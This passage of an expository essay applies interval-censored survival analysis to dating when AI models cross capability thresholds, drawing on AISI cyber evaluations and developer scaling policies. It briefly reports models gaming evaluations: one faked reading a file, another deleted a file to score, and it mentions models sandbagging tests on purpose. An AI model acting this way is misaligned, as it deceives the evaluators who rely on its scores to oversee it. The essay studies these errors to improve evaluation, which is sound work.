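Parametric models replace the free-form curve with one that has a few adjustable numbers. An accelerated failure time model assumes

log T = μ + xβ + σε,

where T is the crossing date, x describes the subject (its developer's computing budget, say), and ε is random variation of a stated form. The quantity exp(β) is a time ratio. If it is 0.8 for a doubling of the budget, lines with twice the budget take 80% as long to cross.

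The form of ε fixes the shape of the curve. One choice gives the Weibull model,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ),

in which λ sets the time scale and κ the direction of the hazard: constant if κ is 1, rising if it is larger. In the log-normal model the logarithm of the crossing date follows a bell curve, and the hazard rises and later falls. Fitting either one means choosing the numbers that maximize the interval likelihood above.

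| Method applied to the five lines | Median crossing (month) | 90% of lines have crossed by (month) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier, first-pass dates | 6 | 8 |
| Kaplan–Meier, midpoints | 4.5 | not reached |
| Turnbull | 4 to 5 | 7 to 8 |
| Weibull, κ fixed at 1 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| Weibull, best κ (about 2) | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Log-normal | 4.4 | 9.2 |

The medians from the interval models are fairly close, but the dates by which 90% of AI models have crossed range from month 7 to almost month 13. The data end at month 8, so any later date comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. The test results don't show which shape is right. They are only 8% more probable under the log-normal model than under the best Weibull, and about half as probable under a constant hazard, which is far too small a difference to reject the constant hazard.

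The parametric curves give a definite median and can describe lines that differ in size or funding. They also spread line B's probability smoothly over its whole interval, which is an improvement only if crossings follow a smooth curve. That is doubtful for public models that change only on release days.

Kornak warns in *Interval-Censored Survival Analysis*, a guide for statistical consultants, that one standard SAS procedure silently drops any subject whose interval begins at zero. It would drop line D, the fastest of the five, and the estimated median would move later.

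### Comparing groups by their hazards

Many analysts would rather not assume a shape for the whole curve when they mainly want to compare groups. A proportional hazards model, often called a Cox model, assumes

h(t; x) = h₀(t) exp(xβ).

The baseline hazard h₀ can have any shape, but a given difference in x multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. That factor, the hazard ratio, might be 2 for developers with large computing budgets compared with other developers.

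Cox's original method uses only the order in which events happen, and intervals often leave that order unknown. Line D crossed by month 3 and line A between months 2 and 4, so either could have been first. Yang (2025), in *Modeling interval-censored event-time data with Stata*, describes a method that uses the full interval likelihood. The method lets the baseline hazard jump only at the endpoints of the observed intervals, then alternates between estimating how the hidden events are spread over those jumps and updating the hazard ratios.

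Yang's example is a modified data set from a study in Bangkok, which followed 1,124 injecting drug users and tested them for HIV about every four months. During the study 133 tested positive, 41 of them at their first follow-up test. Users recorded at the start as having been in jail had a hazard ratio of 1.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 2.42. Even with 133 events, the interval includes both almost no difference and more than a doubling of the rate.

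A test also gave evidence that the hazard ratios did not stay constant over time (p = 0.02). When Yang let the ratios vary instead of estimating a single value for each, the jail ratio rose from about 0.6 at the start to 3.7 after 20 months. Constant ratios are a strong assumption for AI developers too, since an advantage in computing power or staff may matter much more in one year than in the next.

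If everybody tests on the same few dates, Kornak recommends a simpler version. It treats time as a series of periods and models the chance that a subject crosses in each period, given that it has not crossed before:

p = 1 − exp(−exp(α + xβ)),

with a separate α for every period. The exponential of β is still a hazard ratio. This would suit a group of evaluators who agreed to test all model lines every quarter. Among the parametric families, Kornak prefers the Weibull because it is the only accelerated failure time model that also has proportional hazards. A time ratio of r becomes a hazard ratio of r^(−κ), so with κ equal to 2 a time ratio of 0.8 is a hazard ratio of 1.56.

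### Filling in the dates many times

Multiple imputation keeps the convenience of exact dates without pretending that anyone knows them. The analyst draws a random date inside each interval, analyzes the completed data with ordinary methods, and repeats this M times. The final estimate is the average of the M results. Its variance is

W + (1 + 1/M)B,

where W is the average variance within the completed data sets and B is the variance of the estimates between them. Midpoint imputation leaves out B, which is why its confidence intervals tend to be too narrow.

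*Comparing survival functions with interval-censored data* describes two distributions for drawing the imputed dates, one that treats all possible dates within an interval as equally likely and one that weights them by the Turnbull estimate. With Turnbull weights, line A would get a date in (2, 3] two-thirds of the time and in (3, 4] one-third of the time. The quality of the imputed dates then depends heavily on how good the Turnbull estimate is, and with five lines it is poor.

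Test scores can improve the draws. In *Multiple imputation for threshold‐crossing data with interval censoring*, Dorey, Little and Schenker (1993) studied medical measurements that cross a threshold between clinic visits. They drew crossing dates from models that used the values recorded at those visits, and compared this method with the common practice of using the end of the interval. They applied it to patients with hip replacements and to a blood marker for prostate cancer. The same approach can be used for AI evaluations. If the threshold is 50% and a model line scores 48% at its last fail and 90% at its first pass, it probably crossed early in the gap. The interval likelihood doesn't use these scores, only the fail and the pass.

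Imputation is also convenient for estimating the time between two crossings. *Estimating the distribution of the window period for recent HIV infections* studies one such period, from when a person first has detectable antibodies until an antibody measurement crosses a set level. Both dates fall at unknown points between tests. Suppose a model line reaches a lower threshold in (2, 4] months and a higher one in (5, 8] months, so the step between them took between 1 and 6 months. Subtracting the midpoints gives 3.5 months, while repeated draws of both dates show how uncertain the growth rate over that step is.

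Convenience is also much of the appeal of single imputed dates. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* compares imputation with the Turnbull estimator and notes that imputation works with existing software and has explicit formulas for standard errors, while the Turnbull estimator needs custom programming and a bootstrap.

### Bayesian fitting, and a simulation of the main methods

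Bayesian fitting multiplies the interval likelihood by a prior, a distribution that states which parameter values seemed plausible before seeing the data. This gives a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible survival curve and can therefore be used to answer any question about the curve, such as how likely it is that the median crossing came before month 5. With five lines, the prior would strongly influence the posterior. An analyst who has good outside knowledge of how fast models improve can include it in the prior, but readers need to see that prior, and preferably the results under several others.

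*Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (Korley, 2025) compared Turnbull, Weibull and Bayesian estimates on simulated data with known event dates. The samples had 50, 100 or 500 subjects, and the true dates followed either a Weibull or a log-normal distribution. Visits came on a fixed schedule or at random, and the share of censored observations ranged from 10% to more than 70%.

Korley reports an integrated squared error of 0.092 for the Turnbull estimator, with a 95% interval of 0.040 to 0.179. This measure adds up the squared distance between the estimated curve and the true one over time. If it covers the full 15 time units of follow-up, the typical distance is about 8 percentage points. Korley concludes that the Turnbull estimator recovered the true curve best, but doesn't report this error for any other method, so the figures don't establish a ranking.

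The evidence on prediction is also limited. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. It was 0.064 for the Weibull model and 0.066 for a Kaplan–Meier estimate that ignored the intervals, but Korley gives no margin of error for the difference.

For the Bayesian models, ranges meant to contain the true curve 95% of the time at any one date did so 93% to 95% of the time. Ranges meant to contain the whole curve at once did so 88% to 91% of the time, noticeably below the target, although Korley describes both as close to it. Fitting a Weibull model to log-normal data barely reduced cross-validated predictive accuracy, but the plotted curves differed from the true ones in the tails. Computing time for 500 subjects ranged from seconds for the Turnbull estimator to hours for the Bayesian models.

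Korley also imposed artificial visit dates on data from 26 ovarian cancer patients and compared two treatments. The Weibull model estimated that patients survived 1.77 times as long under the second treatment as under the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 3.34. The Bayesian version estimated 1.63, with a range of 0.75 to 3.43, so changing the method did not reduce the uncertainty. Korley's smallest simulated samples had 50 subjects, which is probably more than the number of developers near the frontier.

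### Lines that never cross

All the models so far assume that every line would eventually cross the threshold. But a developer may shut down before its line crosses, and some of the small Pythia runs may never have learned the repetition task. Some thresholds are out of reach because the test is faulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) mentions SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that solves the tasks without cheating would not score 100%.

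A mixture cure model allows for this. (The name comes from cancer patients who are cured and so never relapse.) If a share π of subjects will eventually cross and S(t) is the survival function for those alone, the survival function for everyone is

1 − π + πS(t).

In a mixture cure model, a fraction π of subjects will eventually cross the threshold and the rest never will, so the survival curve levels off at 1 − π instead of falling to zero. Let S(t) be the probability that a subject who will eventually cross has not done so by time t. A subject that crossed between L and R then contributes π[S(L) − S(R)] to the likelihood, and one that has not crossed by L contributes 1 − π + πS(L). *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* applies the model to autism, since most children will never receive the diagnosis however long researchers follow them. *A support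 vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data* extends the model to interval-censored data, using a support vector machine to predict which subjects can have the event and a proportional hazards model for when they have it.

Long observation is needed to distinguish lines that will never cross a threshold from those that have not crossed yet. Suppose 80% of lines will eventually cross. Once half of that 80% have crossed, a line still below the threshold has a 1 in 3 chance of never crossing (0.2 out of 0.2 + 0.4). Once nine-tenths have crossed, the chance is 71%. For this reason, *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* calls for long follow-up and a survival curve that is flat by the end of the study before fitting a cure model.

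The five invented lines give only a loose estimate of the share of lines that never cross. The best fit puts that share at zero, but by the same 15% rule as before, it could be as high as about 55%. Only line E could be one that never crosses, and its last test was in month 7.

### When each subject gets a single look

When each subject is tested only once, statisticians call the results current status data. *Wasserstein GAN-based estimation for conditional distribution function with current status data* gives the example of a survey that tested stored blood samples from five countries for signs of parvovirus infection. A positive sample shows that the person had already caught the virus, and a negative one shows that they had not. Every observation is therefore left- or right-censored, and the curve can be estimated only because subjects were tested at different ages.

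The calculation groups subjects by age at the test and takes the share in each group that has had the event. The true share who have had it can't fall with age, so wherever an older group has a lower share than a younger one, the calculation pools the two. If 3 of 10 subjects at age one, 6 of 10 at age two and 4 of 10 at age three have had the event, the last two groups become 10 of 20, and the estimates are 30%, 50% and 50%. McKeown and Jewell (2010), in *Misclassification of current status data*, adjust this procedure for tests that can be wrong.

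No published study appears to have fitted an interval-censored model to the crossing dates of frontier AI models. The closest study is by Akhtar and colleagues, who checked once whether each of 60 text benchmarks, from 1 to 114 months old, was saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate the best models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard by the gap's estimated standard error. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, and they treat 0.7 or more as saturated.

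By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those under 24 months old and 54.5% of those over 60 months. Akhtar and colleagues relate saturation to age through correlations and regression, but survival analysis could treat each benchmark as a subject, with time measured from its release. The time to saturation lies in (0, age] for a saturated benchmark and in (age, ∞) for any other.

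Taken at face value, the two percentages imply that more than four in ten benchmarks saturate within two years, but that the share oddly rises by only 12 points over the following three years or more. Part of this pattern may be chance, since the trend with age was not statistically significant. Selection probably contributes too. Akhtar and colleagues kept only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and required those taken from developers' reports to appear in at least five, so a benchmark that saturated early and fell out of use would tend to be missing from the older group. They also looked at all the benchmarks at about the same time, so the older ones were built for weaker models, and the data can't separate the effect of age from that of release year.

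Saturation can also reverse. When the top models have similar scores well below perfect, a new type of model may pull ahead and make the benchmark useful again, so a benchmark that appears unsaturated when checked once may have been saturated earlier.

The definition of saturation matters even more. The index uses the square root of the number of questions to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is 0.79, which counts as saturated. Using 400 instead of its square root, 20, gives an index of 0.01, which does not. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change on their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them remained in the same one of five saturation levels. A crossing date for saturation would shift just as easily, and it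 would still be bounded on only one side until someone recorded the leaderboards repeatedly.

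## Evaluations that miss a crossing or report a false one

The interval methods assume that a model line had not yet crossed the threshold whenever it failed an evaluation, and that it had whenever it passed. Real evaluations can be wrong in either direction. A false fail after the crossing makes the recorded date later, and a false pass before the crossing makes it earlier, perhaps by years.

Medical statisticians describe a test by its sensitivity, s, which is the chance that it detects a condition that is present, and its specificity, q, which is the chance that it comes back negative when the condition is absent. For an AI evaluation, 1 − s is the chance of a false fail after the model crosses the threshold, and 1 − q is the chance of a false pass before it does.

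### More tests help with one error and worsen the other

Suppose that each test detects a real crossing with probability s, whatever the other tests found. The first test after the crossing fails with probability 1 − s, the first two both fail with probability (1 − s)², and so on. The sum of these terms is the average number of extra gaps before the first pass:

(1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = (1 − s)/s.

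With s = 0.6 and a test every three months, the extra delay averages two-thirds of a gap, or 2 months. The first test already comes an average of 1.5 months after the crossing, so the first-pass date is 3.5 months late on average.

Using midpoints removes only the 1.5 months. In 40% of cases, the first test after the crossing is a false fail, so the recorded interval starts after the crossing. The Turnbull estimator has the same weakness because it assumes that each recorded interval contains the crossing.

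More tests create more chances for a false pass. If each test before the crossing has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one is 40% in ten tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% in twenty. An evaluator who tests twice as often therefore finds true crossings sooner but also reports more false ones.

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Tests before the crossing | Chance of declaring it too early | Mean delay otherwise |
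|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 10, every 3 months | 40% | 3.5 months |
| One pass | 20, every 1.5 months | 64% | 1.75 months |
| Two consecutive passes | 10, every 3 months | 2% | 11.8 months |
| Two passes on the same day | 10, every 3 months | 2.5% | 6.8 months |

Two consecutive passes nearly eliminate false crossings, but at s = 0.6 they take a long time to arrive. Dating the crossing to the first of the two passes recovers three months of the delay. Running the second test on the same day is better still, at least if its errors are independent of the first test's. With a sensitivity of 0.95 the cost is much smaller, and the two-pass rule adds about 3.5 months to the wait, or half a month if the analyst uses the date of the first pass. (Studies of training runs sometimes use rules of this kind, with checkpoints in place of calendar dates.)

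A single false pass also tends to distort the estimated crossing date more than a single false fail. Among lines that get at least one false pass in ten quarterly tests before the crossing, the first comes at about the fifth test on average, some 16 months early. This assumes that a very weak model is as likely to pass by mistake as one just below the threshold. On most tests it is less likely to, so false passes probably cluster near the crossing and cause less error. Sensitivity changes too, because tests become less likely to miss the crossing as a line keeps improving.

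### When a second test repeats the first one's mistake

The calculations above treat every test as independent. But evaluators usually run the same test suite each time, so a flaw in the suite affects every run.

If the 5% means that one suite in twenty has a loophole any model can use, ten tests with one suite give a 5% chance of a false crossing instead of 40%, but requiring a second pass on the same suite doesn't reduce that chance. False fails are worse, because if s = 0.6 means that four suites in ten cannot detect the capability, lines tested on those suites never get a first pass, no matter how often they are tested.

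Real evaluation suites have flaws of both kinds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) collects examples, mostly from cybersecurity. In one, a model had to extract hidden text from a file. It wrote out a command and the command's correct output without accessing the file, then submitted the right answer. The challenge was evidently in its training data. Another model had to produce output identical to the contents of a file, and got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and printing nothing. A model can also get multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

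False fails can come from the scoring. A model that simulates 90% of a procedure correctly but gets the last step wrong scores zero under pass-or-fail scoring. Whether that zero is a false fail depends on the threshold. The last step matters if the concern is a model acting alone, but a person using the model might complete that step themselves.

Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between the evaluations in a suite, so that testers can judge whether a model got lucky or unlucky. They also suggest randomly varying the details of a task. Both measures make errors more independent, so a second test adds more information. Neither would help much against a model that recognizes tests and underperforms on purpose, because it could fail them all.

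### A model of missed danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) assumes that testers never report a false pass but often miss what a model can do. It places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, y. An AI system has a true level y_t at time t, and tests for anything above that level fail automatically. Below it, tests detect danger at level y at a rate r(y), which the paper calls the test sensitivity. This is a rate per unit of danger, so unlike s it can be larger than 1.

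The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. Its distribution is

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to y_t.

The integral adds up the testing between y and the system's true level. The more testing there is in that range, the less likely it is that all of it misses. For a danger threshold y*, the probability of detecting that the system is beyond it is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t.

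This is zero at the crossing and grows as the system moves further past the threshold. If r is a constant k and danger rises one level per time step, the expected lag is about 1/k steps.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. They compare strong testing with weaker testing that has a quarter of the detection rate. In a second pair of cases, the rate suddenly drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the money to build harder tests. Detection rates of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weaker testing reproduce their results.

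| Testing | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Expected lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong, fading above level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak, fading above level 6 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

"Never" means not by the time the system reaches level 10, the top of the scale. The last row has a shorter average lag than weak testing without the fade, even though the testing is worse, because nobody catches the crossings that steady testing would have caught late, and they drop out of the average. A record of first passes can mislead in the same way, because its delays will look short if evaluators notice only the crossings that are easy to notice.

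If the threshold lies in the range where testing has weakened, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%, even for the evaluators who began with strong tests. Bova and colleagues think competition could weaken testing in this way, because developers racing to release have little time to build tests for dangers that no system has shown yet. They recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

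Bova and colleagues say that they invented all these rates, and they explain why it is hard to infer real ones from published evaluations. Their model also uses a one-dimensional scale and excludes false passes. They define bias as E[ŷ | y_t] − y_t and call it positive, but ŷ can never exceed y_t, so the bias is negative by their formula. The estimate is too low by about half a level with strong testing and about two levels with weak testing.

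Their assumption about repeated tests is nearly the opposite of the one behind (1 − s)/s. Under it, a test that missed a capability once will miss it again as long as the suite stays the same, so only tests at newly reached levels add information. Testing more often then shortens the wait for the next test but does not recover what the suite has already missed. Real evaluations probably fall between the two assumptions. A model's answers vary from run to run, so repeating a test catches some misses, but not those that occur because the suite lacks the right tasks.

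### How many attempts a model gets

An AI model can attempt the same task many times on the same day, whereas a patient can seldom repeat a test many times during a clinic visit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a model must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

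The model completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts at the first evaluation and 6 of 10 at the second. Whether and when it crossed the threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If one completion is enough, it had crossed by the first evaluation. If it must succeed in at least half of its attempts, it seems to have crossed between the two checkpoints. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the first evaluation and 26% to 88% for the second. If there were no real difference between the checkpoints, nine completions in twenty attempts would be split at least this unevenly 37% of the time.

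AISI has another reason to think the newer checkpoint was stronger. That checkpoint finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

If the threshold is a single completion, the chance of seeing the crossing is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 41% chance in five. It needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, since they are compatible with success rates of up to about 26%, and five failures are compatible with rates of up to 45%.

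The claim that Mythos Preview was first depends partly on how many attempts older models had. AISI gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts at its full budget of 100 million tokens, but four older models had only five, and two more had none above 10 million tokens. An older model with a small chance of finishing could easily have failed every attempt. Opus 4.6 stopped halfway on average, which makes it less likely that it could have finished but doesn't rule it out.

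The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post reports 3. The difference doesn't change the result for either threshold. But a model with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts, and the evaluation date would then be recorded as a last fail instead of a first pass.

When the threshold is a success rate, more attempts reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a model must succeed in at least half of its attempts to pass. With ten attempts, a model whose true rate is 30% passes by mistake 15% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 60% fails by mistake 17% of the time. With forty attempts, the figures are under 1% and about 7%. An evaluator who can run forty attempts a year may do better to run them all on one day than to run ten each quarter, though this lengthens the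 wait between tests. When the threshold is a single completion, extra attempts make it easier to pass, so the threshold's definition must include the number of attempts. Scores that combine many tasks, such as METR's time horizons, also have sampling error.

### Weak prompting, tools and budgets

If the test setup prevents a model from using a capability, more attempts won't reveal it. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. It can happen when the prompt is poor, when the scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools) is too simple, or when the model runs out of tokens before it finishes.

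In its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. It estimates that six of the tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. Whether GPT-5.5 meets a threshold of all six tasks therefore depends only on the token limit.

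AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. Without the limit, though, success rates are so high that it can't calculate time horizons. Its results are still useful for tracking change under fixed conditions, but the dates they give for crossing a threshold will generally be later than when anyone could first have got the same performance from the models. The larger budget on the simulated networks also understated what Mythos Preview could do, since it was still improving at 100 million tokens.

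The resulting delay can be estimated if the growth rate is known. Suppose that the longest task a model can complete doubles every four months, and that a weak setup halves the measured length. Every crossing then appears four months late, but the measured growth rate is still correct. If the setup instead halves the measured length at the start of a 24-month period and cuts it to a quarter by the end, the delay grows from four months to eight. Six doublings then seem to take 28 months instead of 24, and the doubling time looks like 4.7 months. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so a fixed token limit may well make growth look slower than it is. Better prompting and scaffolds adopted during the period have the opposite effect and make growth look faster.

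AISI's newer and harder network, Zero Energy, shows how one evaluation can be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Such a consistent difference makes bad luck an unlikely explanation for the older model's failures. But GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped each run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures.

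AISI expects that better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve the results, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, which leaves some doubt about the passes if the threshold is solving the network as AISI designed it. AISI had also turned off one of the systems' usual protections and included no human defenders, so a pass on Zero Energy doesn't show that a model could do the same on a defended company network.

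Developers can't run evaluations constantly, but they can allow for missed crossings. In the approach described in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they choose a pass condition that falls a safety buffer short of the real threshold. The buffer may be an amount of effective compute or a number of months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to run such "early warning evaluations" more often, or to adjust the alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer too small.

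Less sensitive tests require a much longer buffer. With perfect quarterly tests, a three-month buffer guarantees a warning before the crossing. If each test independently has a 0.6 probability of detecting that a model has entered the buffer, three tests give a warning 94% of the time and four give one 97% of the time, so a developer who wants 95% needs a buffer of about a year. Because the alarm is designed to come before the crossing, an analyst who uses its date as the crossing date will place the crossing too early by up to the length of the buffer.

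### Building test errors into the estimate

Statisticians can include both errors in the likelihood. For each gap in which the crossing could lie, they multiply the probability that it lies there by the probability of the observed results if it does. The likelihood for a line is the sum of these products. A date can therefore remain possible even if it conflicts with a test result.

Suppose a line fails in months 3, 6 and 9 and passes in month 12, with s = 0.6 and q = 0.95. Suppose also that, before the tests, it was equally likely to cross in each of the four quarters or after month 12.

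| Crossing date | Probability of the four results | Probability of this date, given the results |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3] | 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.038 | 4% |
| (3, 6] | 0.95 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.091 | 10% |
| (6, 9] | 0.95² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.217 | 24% |
| (9, 12] | 0.95³ × 0.6 = 0.514 | 57% |
| After month 12 | 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.043 | 5% |

If the tests were accurate, the model line would certainly have crossed the threshold between months 9 and 12. Here the chance is only 57%, and most of the remaining probability is on a crossing before month 9. The same calculation can handle a model line that passes in June and fails in September, for which the ordinary method has no valid interval.

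*Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* uses these patterns to study the onset of Alzheimer's disease, with a hazard model that treats time as a series of visits. A typical patient has a run of true negatives, then some false negatives after the disease begins, and finally a true positive. *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses* (2026) adds test errors to a model whose baseline hazard can take any shape, and allows for a terminal event that ends observation. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity are known from earlier research and that a subject's test results are independent given the true disease status. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI evaluations, because nobody has published reliable values of s and q for most capability tests, and a shared test suite makes errors recur.

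First-pass dates alone are little help in estimating s. *A note on the catch-up time method* explains that in cancer screening, the detection rate at a first screening equals the share of people with cancer multiplied by the test's sensitivity. A detection rate of 30% could mean that 30% of subjects have cancer and the test finds every case, or that 50% have it and the test finds 60% of cases. To tell these apart, researchers need data on cancers that doctors diagnose after a negative screening. The AI equivalent would be a model that fails an evaluation and then turns out to have the capability, perhaps because a user or another evaluator gets the model to demonstrate it. A public record of such cases would help researchers estimate s, though it would probably leave out many misses.

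Frequent testing offers another way to estimate test error. *The Natural History of Trachoma Infection and Disease in a Gambian Cohort* estimates the accuracy of tests for an eye infection together with how long the infection lasts. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which each person's true state changes over time and is observed only through imperfect tests. When results flip back and forth faster than infections could plausibly come and go, the model attributes the flips to test error.

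AI evaluators have an advantage here, because a saved model doesn't change between attempts. If the same weights pass a test once and fail it later under the same conditions, the difference must come from chance in the model's answers or in the test. Repeating the test on one checkpoint therefore measures this random error directly, but it can't measure errors that every attempt shares, such as those from leaked answers or a bad scaffold.

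A better evaluation of the same model can expose some of these errors. *An augmented likelihood approach for the Cox proportional hazards model* combines patients' own yearly reports of a disease, which contain errors, with a gold-standard assessment. An evaluator could similarly run a cheap automated test on every release and examine some models thoroughly, with expert prompting, a strong scaffold and a large budget. Comparing the two sets of results would show how often the cheap test errs, provided the evaluator doesn't examine only the models that looked close to the threshold. Without such a check, the analyst can repeat the calculation with several values of s and q. If s were 0.9 in the example above, the probability that the crossing came between months 9 and 12 would rise from 57% to 85%.

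## Schedules that depend on how capable a model is expected to be

Suppose a model line fails a test at month 0 and crosses the threshold at month 6. Staff notice a jump in its performance and test it again at month 6.5, and it passes. The test results place the crossing in (0, 6.5], and the midpoint of that interval is month 3.25, almost three months too early. The first-pass date is only half a month late, so the usual correction of using the midpoint makes the estimate worse.

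The midpoint fails because it ignores what the six months without a test tell us. If the line had crossed in month 2, staff would probably have noticed the jump and tested it by month 3. This breaks the earlier assumption that test dates carry no information beyond the results, which in symbols is

P(T ≤ t | last fail at L, first pass at R) = P(T ≤ t | L < T ≤ R).

The right-hand side is what we would believe about the crossing time if we knew only that it fell between L and R. When the two sides differ, the schedule is informative about when the crossing happened.

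The Turnbull estimator can be even less accurate than the midpoint. For example, suppose twelve lines all fail a test at month 0, one line crosses the threshold at each of months 1 through 12, and each line is tested again half a month after it crosses. The shortest interval, (0, 1.5], lies inside all the others, so the estimator assigns all the probability to that interval.

| Method | Median crossing (month) | Time from first to last crossing |
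|---|---|---|
| True dates | 6.5 | 11 months |
| First-pass dates | 7 | 11 months |
| Midpoints | 3.5 | 5.5 months |
| Turnbull | 1.5 or earlier | 1.5 months at most |

Adding more lines with the same kind of schedule would not help. Using the midpoints also makes the lines appear to cross the threshold in half the time they actually took.

The midpoint can also be too late. A developer who expects a model to pass, and would then have to add expensive safeguards, might put off the test. If capability crossed the threshold at month 1 and the test came at month 6.5, the interval would again be (0, 6.5], but its midpoint would be more than two months late. The interval alone doesn't show which of these errors occurred.

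Deliberate scheduling is harmless if the analyst knows what the evaluators knew. *Estimating optimal tailored active surveillance strategy under interval censoring* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses data on men with low-grade prostate cancer whose doctors monitor the disease instead of operating immediately. The men have a blood test every three months, but biopsies only at 6, 12 and 24 months and then every two years. Liang and colleagues assume that the biopsy dates are independent of when the cancer progresses. A doctor who brought a biopsy forward because of a worrying blood test would violate that assumption, but an analyst with the blood results could allow for it. Likewise, if a developer tests after every large training run, an analyst who knows the dates of the runs can include them in the statistical model. The analyst cannot adjust for hunches or internal results that nobody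 outside the company sees.

### What prompts a test at the large developers

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for full evaluations every three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round finished three days late while staff improved their methods for drawing out the model's capabilities. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because it had found that the three-month schedule made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

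Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first ran a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a full one. It did if automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The company measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. The officer in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment in other cases.

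The company promised to make the preliminary check "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a firm commitment to full testing at least every six months would be better. In a reply, someone who appears to work at Anthropic argues that the policy already contains that commitment. The disagreement matters more for the compute trigger than for the six-month one, because somebody has to run the automated tests to find a fourfold gain. If they ran them every two months and full testing then took a month, as Anthropic intended, the result could come three months after the trigger.

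Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall risk from its models as well as their capabilities. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps that reporting interval and has no fourfold compute trigger. The reports must include evaluation results for the models they cover, but need not include a statement that a model was below a threshold on any particular day.

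A Risk Report may describe Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff start using just after that date could go seven months without appearing in one. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The timing of that analysis therefore depends on when staff notice the change.

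Anthropic also revised some of the thresholds between April and July, changing its definition of automated AI research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. If a model fails under one definition and a later model passes under another, the two results don't bound a single crossing date.

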